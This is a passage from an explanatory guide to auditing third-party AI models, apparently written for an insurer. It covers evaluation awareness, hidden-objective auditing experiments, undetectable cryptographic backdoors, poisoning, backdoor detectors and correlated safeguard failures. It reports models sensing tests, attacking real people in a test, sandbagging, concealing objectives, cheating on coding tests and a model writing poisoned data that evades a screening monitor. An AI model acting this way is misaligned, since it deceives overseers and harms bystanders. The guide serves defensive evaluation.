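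The 96% in this example comes from a real test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. Evaluators can't assume that such a model takes their scenarios for real, which makes its good behaviour in them weaker evidence.

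The figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion. The model can also consider a possibility without concluding that it is true. To judge whether the model is more suspicious in tests than in real use, one would need to know how often it considers the same possibility while doing real work. The figure also doesn't apply to the insurer's tests, because a scenario that gives an AI agent a chance to do something forbidden looks much more like an alignment evaluation than a routine question about a dental claim does.

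Anthropic has published a figure that comes closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices changed, or by how much. The objection is right, because a customer who wants to correct a failure rate needs to know the size and direction of the change.

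In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better in later experiments, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. Outputs alone are unlikely to settle that question, since both explanations predict good behaviour in tests.

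Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July scenario in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that excuses harm by wrongly deciding that nothing is real could do the same after release.

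Sandbagging is harder to detect from outputs, because a model that deliberately fails can look just like a weaker model. Fine-tuning can help, as in the example of the 50 solved files, because training that rewards correct answers can bring out an ability the model was holding back.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test whether inside access helps auditors by planting a behaviour in a model and scoring the auditors on whether they find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers. The researchers taught a language model about flaws in such reward models, trained it to exploit some of those flaws, and then trained it to conceal this objective. The model also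 exploited flaws that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their methods included searches of the training data, attempts to provoke revealing answers, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that a person can often recognise and name. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

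The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only one team. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a larger test. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some copies learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents that described it. Each copy then had one of two kinds of training against confessing. Covering every combination took 56 models.

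An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 did the auditing, so the researchers could repeat each investigation 16 times with each set of tools. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which counted as a success if any of them was right. That is a generous standard, because a real auditor who reported ten suspicions, nine of them false, would not be very helpful.

| Tools given to the agent | Access required | Success rate |
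|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied passages for the model to continue as raw text | Outputs and control of the input format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's side | Outputs and control of the input format | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor supplies | Outputs and control of the input format | 51.6% |
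| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model honest | Internal activity | 22.3% |

The most successful tools used an auxiliary model to generate varied prompts and needed no access to the internals of the model being tested. Without the auxiliary model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. White-box tools, which do need that access, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, those that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools.

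Sheshadri and colleagues investigated why tools that revealed relevant evidence often failed to help. Sometimes the agent did not use them. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw-text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools gave false leads. Models with altered activations often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Even good evidence could be hard to interpret. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

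White-box tools had some successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder and 15 of 16 with the raw-text tool.

AuditBench therefore weakens any simple claim that more access produces better audits. It doesn't show that inside access is worthless, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and a more capable investigator might make better use of the evidence. All the main results also come from one base model. The planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave recognisable traces. On the hardest models, which had learned from sample conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The average success rate on these models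 was 22.2%, so an auditor who finds nothing in one has learned very little.

The usual levels of access also leave out how much control the auditor has over the model's input. The three best tools in the table count as black-box because the auditor sees only outputs, but the auditor must also be able to remove the chat format or write the start of the model's reply. A hosted service may forbid both. Two customers who each have "black-box access" can therefore have quite different chances of finding a hidden behaviour.

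### Interpretability as evidence

Tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, have improved since the first auditing games. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into sentences. It uses two copies of a language model: one writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so a good description has to carry much of the information in the activation.

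Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so in its output. An auditor reading only the outputs would have missed them. Agents with the tool also outperformed the baselines on an automated auditing benchmark, even without access to the target model's training data. But the tool's training rewards reconstruction rather than truth, so a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

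In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how neural networks work, and now concentrates on research that can help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

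An auditor can thus use these tools to support a claim that a model shows signs of a particular problem, especially if a second method gives the same result, but not yet to show that a model has no hidden problems. The tools are nonetheless becoming more necessary. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves auditors less to read in its outputs.

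### Access for the claims assistant

The insurer should start by testing the hosted model's outputs. It can estimate how often the model uses a wrong file by sending it many cases, most of them with documents that closely resemble the right one. The cases should look like the assistant's normal traffic, with the same instructions and untidy customer questions, so that the model is less likely to treat them as tests. Statistical methods can extrapolate from the results to some failures too rare to appear in the sample.

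The insurer can also ask for access that would place little burden on the developer and does not involve handing over the weights. Output probabilities would reveal near misses, and control of the input format would let the insurer use the techniques that worked best in AuditBench. A developer might still refuse either request, because probabilities make a model easier to copy and raw text input can bypass safety training.

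The insurer cannot tell from outputs whether the hosted model hides an ability or behaves differently when it detects a test. It has to rely on someone with deeper access, either the developer or an outside auditor. It should ask what the auditor could see, how long the work took, and whether the developer could change the report. If no such audit exists, the insurer should record the risk as unmeasured rather than zero.

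The classifier presents the opposite problem. The insurer can query it without limit, attack it with gradients, fine-tune it and read its activations, but knows little about who trained it or on what. Ordinary output testing should still come first, because the main worry is that the classifier mislabels requests, and those errors show up in its outputs. White-box work is worth doing because the contractor or the unknown uploader could have planted a trigger that no ordinary set of claims questions would contain. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors can escape even an auditor who holds the weights, so a clean result would lower the insurer's estimate of that risk without removing it. Because the adapter is a separate file, the insurer can also run the classifier with and without the contractor's changes and examine every request on which the two versions disagree, which it can't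 do with the hosted model.

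## Testing a model that someone else trained or adapted

The insurer has two model files from other people, the classifier it downloaded and the adapter its contractor trained. Before using them to sort real requests, the insurer can check that each file is the right one, that it is safe to open, that the software around it has no known flaws, and that the model behaves properly. The behaviour tests come last because they require loading the file.

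### Checking the file

A matching hash confirms that the insurer has the supplier's file. The calculation uses only the bytes in that file, so the insurer cannot use the hash to learn how the supplier trained the model.

Cesarano and Monperrus consider an attacker who breaks into an honest developer's training cluster and produces a backdoored model. The developer signs the model as usual, and every later check succeeds. Retraining on clean machines would not expose the attack, because even honest training runs don't produce identical models. A signed record of how the developer built the model doesn't solve this, because the buyer still has to trust the signer and the signer's machines. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest reducing the number of steps that need trust. Quantisation, for example, can be a repeatable calculation, so a buyer who has the full-precision model could redo it and compare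 hashes. The buyer would then have to trust only the training.

A model file should contain only numbers, but some formats can also hold code that runs when the file is loaded. In February 2024, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. The insurer should ask for a format that stores no code, such as safetensors, read any scripts that come with the model, scan the file before opening it, and load it first on an isolated machine with no claim records. These precautions protect the insurer's computers, but they don't remove a backdoor in the model's parameters, because it consists of ordinary numbers that a safe format also stores.

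The insurer can match public advisories against its inventory to find known flaws in the programs that load and run the model, as it could for LiteLLM. Advisories won't reveal a backdoor that only its maker knows about.

Behaviour tests can catch misconduct that a model doesn't hide. In an Anthropic experiment, a human-led audit correctly distinguished three models that openly sabotaged their work from two harmless ones. An automated auditing agent working alone exposed only one of the three.

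Ordinary tests are much worse at detecting a backdoor. Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in one request in ten million. A test on 10,000 past requests then has a 0.1% chance of including it. But the attacker can send the trigger every day. The insurer therefore can't use a failure rate measured on ordinary requests to estimate how often a backdoor will cause harm.

### Undetectable backdoors

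Cryptographers have shown that in some cases no practical test would detect a backdoor planted by whoever trained the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate on the bank's test data. But the company keeps a secret key, and for a fee it tells applicants how to alter a few minor digits of the loan amount so that the classifier always approves them.

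In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a classifier and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input very slightly so that its classification flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one without the key. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size.

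The more general of their two constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many valid ones. The attacker treats each input as a message *m* followed by a space *z* that might contain a signature, and adds a signature check to the original classifier *h*:

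- if *z* is a valid signature of *m*, output whatever the attacker wants;
- otherwise, output *h*(*m*, *z*).

Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature. At a common security level, forging one takes about 2^128 steps, or roughly 10^22 years at a billion steps a second. An auditor who can only query the classifier will therefore see the same answers the original would have given.

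Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for any classifier, provided one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist, though nobody has proved it. The construction also stops other people from copying the attack, because someone who sees many altered inputs still can't produce a new one.

This theorem assumes black-box access, so it doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will stay hidden from someone who can inspect the model. An auditor with the model's full description might notice that it contains a signature check, but still can't feasibly find an input that sets off the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to disguise the check, although they show that a shallow neural network can perform it for some signature schemes.

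Their white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which fills the first layer of a small network with random numbers and trains only the last layer. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, hiding a pattern in them. Adding the secret key to an input reverses the sign of every feature, and so reverses the classification. An auditor with all the weights and training data can't feasibly detect the pattern, assuming that certain problems are hard to solve on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron, assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. These backdoors are easy to copy, because anyone who sees an input before and after the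 change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Further training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network would at least notice that it learned nothing. Another defence adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's answers. This works if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes.

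The theorems rule out a general test that could certify any model from an untrusted trainer as clean. They don't show that ordinary models contain backdoors, or how likely one is. The white-box theorem also doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and learn nearly all their parameters by gradient descent. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that kind of training. They also note that statistical defences tend to expose backdoors made by poisoning the training data, so a detector may well catch an attacker who uses simpler methods.

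### How well backdoor detectors work

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a programme on detecting backdoors, which it calls trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but in large ones the signs of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs much more computing power and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. Reese and colleagues nonetheless consider traditional detection obsolete for today's large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed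 phrase.

Researchers have since reported good results on language models under narrower conditions. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner samples text from a model without giving it a prompt, because a model that has memorised its poisoned training examples may reproduce the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

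The scanner may do worse when the trigger is not a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. Comparing the suspect model with another model made that text stand out, although the text would not have triggered the backdoor.

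A clean scan therefore lowers suspicion more for some kinds of trigger than for others. Suppose the insurer starts with a 1% suspicion that its classifier has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors with the kind of trigger the attacker would use, and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the suspicion to about 0.12%. If it catches only 10% of them, the suspicion falls only to about 0.9%.

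Attackers can also adapt to a known detector. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) examined the parameters of two small language models without running them. The method ranked every token in the vocabulary and put part of the real trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed on models that the attacker had trained to evade it. Traces of the trigger remained in particular places in the weights, but the method's rule for combining the evidence no longer picked them out.

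False alarms make a scanner less useful to a company that checks many files. *TokenScanner* (2026) flagged 96.55% of backdoored adapters for image generators, but also 10.95% of clean ones. If one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, a company that scanned 1,000 would get about 110 alarms, only one of them real. It would need a quick second test for the flagged files, and TokenScanner helps by suggesting likely triggers to try.

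Backdoors are hardest to detect when a buyer sees only a model's outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that repeatedly feeds a model's answers back to it. Across six models, the method found triggers in an average of 2.16% of iterations, compared with 0.83% for repeating the same prompt. At that rate, and if iterations were independent, a buyer would need about 137 of them for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. With a false-alarm rate of 0.17% per iteration, a clean model would have a 21% chance of raising at least one alarm over those 137 iterations. The detection rate also varied widely between models. It was 7% on Qwen-3, while neither method found anything on one of the other models.

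An input that makes a model misbehave may not be the trigger that someone planted. In a 2023 competition, contestants knew the harmful outputs and had to find the triggers that produced them. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) report in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* that finding some input that produced the outputs was much easier than recovering the original triggers. A buyer who blocks the input that a scanner found may therefore leave the planted trigger working.

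Removing a backdoor is harder still. Simple probes of a model's activations have detected when a test model was about to misbehave, with scores above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same kind of signal to switch off the backdoors in 16 models, but this worked no better than pushing the activations in random directions. Reese and colleagues also regard complete removal as unsolved. If the insurer finds a backdoor in its classifier, it should replace the classifier.

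### Experiments with poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model without direct access to it by adding bad examples to its training data, which is known as poisoning. Researchers used to measure the threat by the percentage of the data that was poisoned, which suggested that large models were safer because an attacker would need to supply an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models ranged from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones received proportionally more clean text. Each model's data also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make it produce gibberish after a particular trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size,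 even though those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model behaved normally without the trigger and did about as well on standard capability tests.

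These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. In a smaller experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Even so, a supplier who says that only a tiny fraction of its data came from unknown sources has not shown that the data is safe, because a tiny fraction of a huge dataset can easily contain 250 documents.

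Suppliers also screen their data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write training data that would pass a screening monitor but make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would pursue aims its developers did not intend. Claude could practise against the monitor, which resembled one that Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by presenting the misaligned behaviour as fiction or role-play. In *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, Voss (2026) reports that Claude produced nine such datasets and that the researchers reproduced the effect on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and on the open-weight model Qwen 3.6 27B.

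Balcells Obeso and colleagues call the game deliberately one-sided, and Anthropic uses the monitor alongside other defences. The experiment doesn't measure how often poisoned data gets past screening in real use, but it does show why a monitor's catch rate means little against an attacker who can practise. If a monitor stops 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one through.

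A buyer might instead train a trial model on the suspect data and check how it behaves. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that this can fail too. They used 5,000 lists of numbers from a model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but each prompt requesting a list mentioned the name Michael. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists from prompts without that name, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for longer on the original lists did not have this effect.

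Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave two possible causes for the hidden trait: the task (listing numbers) and the trigger (the name). Training tends to favour the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where *L* is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

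L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples, *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the poisoned behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 0.03. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the fit to the measured 0% and 72% is not strong evidence for the model. The model also doesn't explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean data.

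Most of these experiments used small models and adapters, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. But the setting is close to the insurer's. A set of labelled requests bought by its contractor might appear harmless when tested alone. Mixing it with the insurer's own requests, which look similar but lack the trigger, could create the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify each source, such as distinctive templates, before mixing the data, though they have not tested this. In any case, the insurer needs to test the model trained on the full mixture.

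### Why safety results do not carry over to an adapted model

A safety result applies only to the exact parameters the evaluator tested. Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation change the parameters, often without changing the model's name.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on as few as ten harmful examples removed much of its safety training. Ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the safety of the models they tested, though by less, so a contractor who adapts a model can damage its safeguards by accident.

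The damage may also appear only in certain contexts. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples, a fifth of which showed the model cheating on a small task after instructions to care only about passing a grading script. Given those instructions again, the fine-tuned model produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time at its worst point in training, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. With an ordinary assistant prompt, the rate was 4.5%. Repeating the base model's safety test with the ordinary prompt would therefore have missed the harm. Narrow fine-tuning can also cause misalignment in all contexts. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found this outcome to be more stable than misalignment confined to the training task.

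Some people remove safety behaviour on purpose. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited out the model's tendency to refuse requests. Some have been downloaded millions of times. A safety report on the original model doesn't apply to these versions, but a buyer might not realise that a model is derived from one of them if its name doesn't show it.

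When a developer merges models by averaging their parameters, the merged model's behaviour may not fall between those of its parents. For example, suppose two models each compute a warning score by multiplying two parameters, and refuse a request when the score is 1. The first model's parameters are 1 and 1, and the second's are −1 and −1, so both score 1 and refuse. Averaging gives parameters of 0 and 0 and a score of 0, so the merged model complies. Real merges usually combine closely related models, which makes such a complete failure less likely, but merging safe models can still produce an unsafe one. A merged model can also inherit a fault from any parent, so the insurer would need to know about every parent.

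Quantisation makes smaller changes. Cesarano and Monperrus note that it can measurably affect accuracy on tasks that need precise numerical reasoning or involve close decisions. Suppose the insurer's classifier sends a request to a member of staff when its score exceeds 0.50, and quantisation shifts scores by up to 0.01. If 2% of requests score between 0.49 and 0.51, quantisation could change where as many as 20,000 requests a month are sent. Overall accuracy might stay the same, because new errors could offset the ones that disappeared. The insurer would see the change only by comparing the two versions request by request.

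### Which tests to repeat after a change

Each kind of change needs a different amount of retesting. The tests should always run on the finished model, with the same instructions and settings it will have when customers use it.

| Change | What to test again | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| New file format, same parameters | Hash, unsafe code, a sample of past requests | Any difference in answers, since there should be almost none |
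| New software or hardware for running the model | Known vulnerabilities, a sample of past requests | Small numerical changes that alter close decisions |
| Quantisation | All behaviour tests, plus a backdoor scan of the quantised copy | Requests on which the two versions disagree |
| Fine-tuning or a new adapter | File checks, all behaviour and safety tests, a backdoor scan | Lost refusals, and behaviour that appears only with prompts resembling the training data |
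| Merging | The same tests as for fine-tuning | Faults known in any parent, and new faults found in none of them |
| New base model under an existing adapter | Everything, after retraining the adapter for the new base | Errors caused by a mismatch between the two |

If the insurer can't run every test after every change, it should first test for the failures that would do the most damage, then compare the model's answers to a fixed set of past requests before and after the change. Many disagreements would justify running the full set of tests. Even if there are few, the model could still have a backdoor, because the fixed set of requests almost certainly lacks the trigger.

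The insurer should store each result with the test settings and the hashes of the tested model and adapter. If the contractor later sends a "slightly smaller version" of the adapter, the new hash will show that the old results came from a different file.

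## Testing the assembled system

The insurer can't add up the test results for each part of the claims assistant to get the risk of the whole, even if every part has good results. Each part's failure rate depends on its inputs, and in the finished assistant many of those inputs come from other parts. The sum can be too high because a filter may catch an earlier part's mistake, or too low because two parts may together cause harm that neither would cause alone.

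### Cascades

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses "cascade" for the way the parts of an AI system alter one another's inputs, so that their effects accumulate.

They illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that a company provides for its employees' mental health. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database supplies the employee's recent messages, which mention project deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service classifies this as a mental health crisis. The company's server then sends a crisis plan and the context to an open-weight language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. The employee, who had a moment of stress, now has a high-priority case and a formal report on file.

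This can happen without any part of the chatbot malfunctioning. The outside service might have classified the sentence as harmless without the messages about late nights, so an evaluator who tested the service on single sentences would see no problem. An evaluator who tested only the language model might see a suitable reply to a person in crisis. A test of the whole chatbot would reveal the unnecessary report, but not whether to change the database search, the crisis service or the rule for filing reports.

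Different organisations run these parts, and each usually sees and controls only its own. The insurer has the same problem with its filters. If it sends a vendor's filter only the draft answer, the filter can't tell whether a name in the draft belongs to the customer who asked or to somebody else. The vendor doesn't know who is logged in, and the insurer doesn't know what the filter looks for, so both could test their own software thoroughly without noticing the problem.

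The order in which parts run may not be fixed either. Neumann and Singh point out that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, can choose their tools while running. If an agent has five tools and can make up to four calls, it has 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 possible sequences, before counting the different inputs to each call. The insurer can reduce that number by forbidding sequences the assistant doesn't need, such as issuing a payment straight after a document search.

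Neumann and Singh make an argument about what audits overlook, but they don't measure how often cascades cause harm. Measurements exist for one kind of interaction, in which safeguards fail at the same time.

### Two filters that miss the same leaks

In theory, adding safeguards is very effective. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the stack has ten techniques and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion times.

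When several components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that these failures can defeat redundancy, as the shared power supply did for the reactor's two pumps. The insurer's filters would have a similar weakness if they shared an underlying model.

Suppose each filter misses a fraction *p* of leaks. If they miss leaks independently, both miss *p*² of them. If they always miss the same leaks, both miss *p*, which is larger by *p* − *p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). The correlation between their misses, *ρ*, measures how far the filters have moved from the first case towards the second:

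P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each filter misses 1% of leaks, independent filters both miss 0.01%. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is:

0.0001 + (0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.005

About 0.5% of leaks get past both filters, roughly fifty times the rate the insurer would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. When one filter misses a leak, the other also misses it about half the time. A vendor's 1% miss rate covers all the leaks in its test, but the second filter in a chain matters only for leaks that the first one missed.

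The fault tree for the claims assistant used a miss rate of 10% for each filter. Its other figures imply 100 drafts a month that contain another customer's records, so the correlation changes the estimate as follows:

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 1% | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Disclosures a month at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 5.5% | 5.5 |
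| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10 |

Assuming that filters fail independently causes a larger error when the filters are better. At a correlation of 0.5, the assumption understates joint misses about fivefold for filters that each miss 10% of cases and about fiftyfold for filters that each miss 1%.

### How often safeguards fail together

Software teams that work separately can still make the same mistakes. To make software more reliable, several teams can write the same program and let the versions vote on the answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption on 27 independently written versions of one program and found that similar errors often arose in different versions. According to course notes from the University of Washington, extra versions may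 bring an additive benefit, but not a multiplicative one.

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected from random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A buyer who chooses the two best models on the market is therefore unlikely to get independent checks.

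The 60% figure can't be used as *ρ* because it covers only questions that both models got wrong, and doesn't measure how often they were wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between models' errors. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

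Kohli converts the average correlation into a number of effective votes, where *k* is the number of models:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine models with a correlation of 0.39, this gives about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

An average can also hide where an extra check is useful. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that Kohli's measure isn't designed to detect value concentrated in a small group of cases. For example, a check that is redundant on most questions may still be valuable when the other models are almost evenly split.

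Either of the insurer's filters can block an answer on its own. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that work this way, checking each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database, before the agent can carry it out. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have stopped. Two language models each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both models, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. At that correlation, the insurer should expect about five disclosures a month instead of one.

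Pairing a language model with a different kind of safeguard worked much better. Yang also tested a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the harmful actions, more than the language model did. But together the rules and one language model missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules were less accurate than a language model, but adding them helped more because they missed different actions.

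Improving a safeguard's own score may not improve the system as a whole. When Yang added rules about cloud computing, the rule set's miss rate fell by about a fifth, but the new rules caught none of the actions that any group of three language models had missed.

Yang's results don't show that rules and language models are always independent. Nobody in the study tried to evade the safeguards, but someone who had read the rules could word a harmful action to get around all 174. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set of cases from areas they weren't written for. Safeguards that don't share a model can also fail together, because some cases are hard for every safeguard. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the overlap between language models to difficulty, depending on how one measures it. Buying filters built on two different models would not remove that part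 of the overlap.

The insurer's best second filter may be a simple program that compares every policy number in a draft with the logged-in customer's. It would miss a psychiatric diagnosis with no policy number attached, but it would catch a wrong policy number that a language model might overlook in fluent, harmless-looking prose.

### Combinations of models and agents

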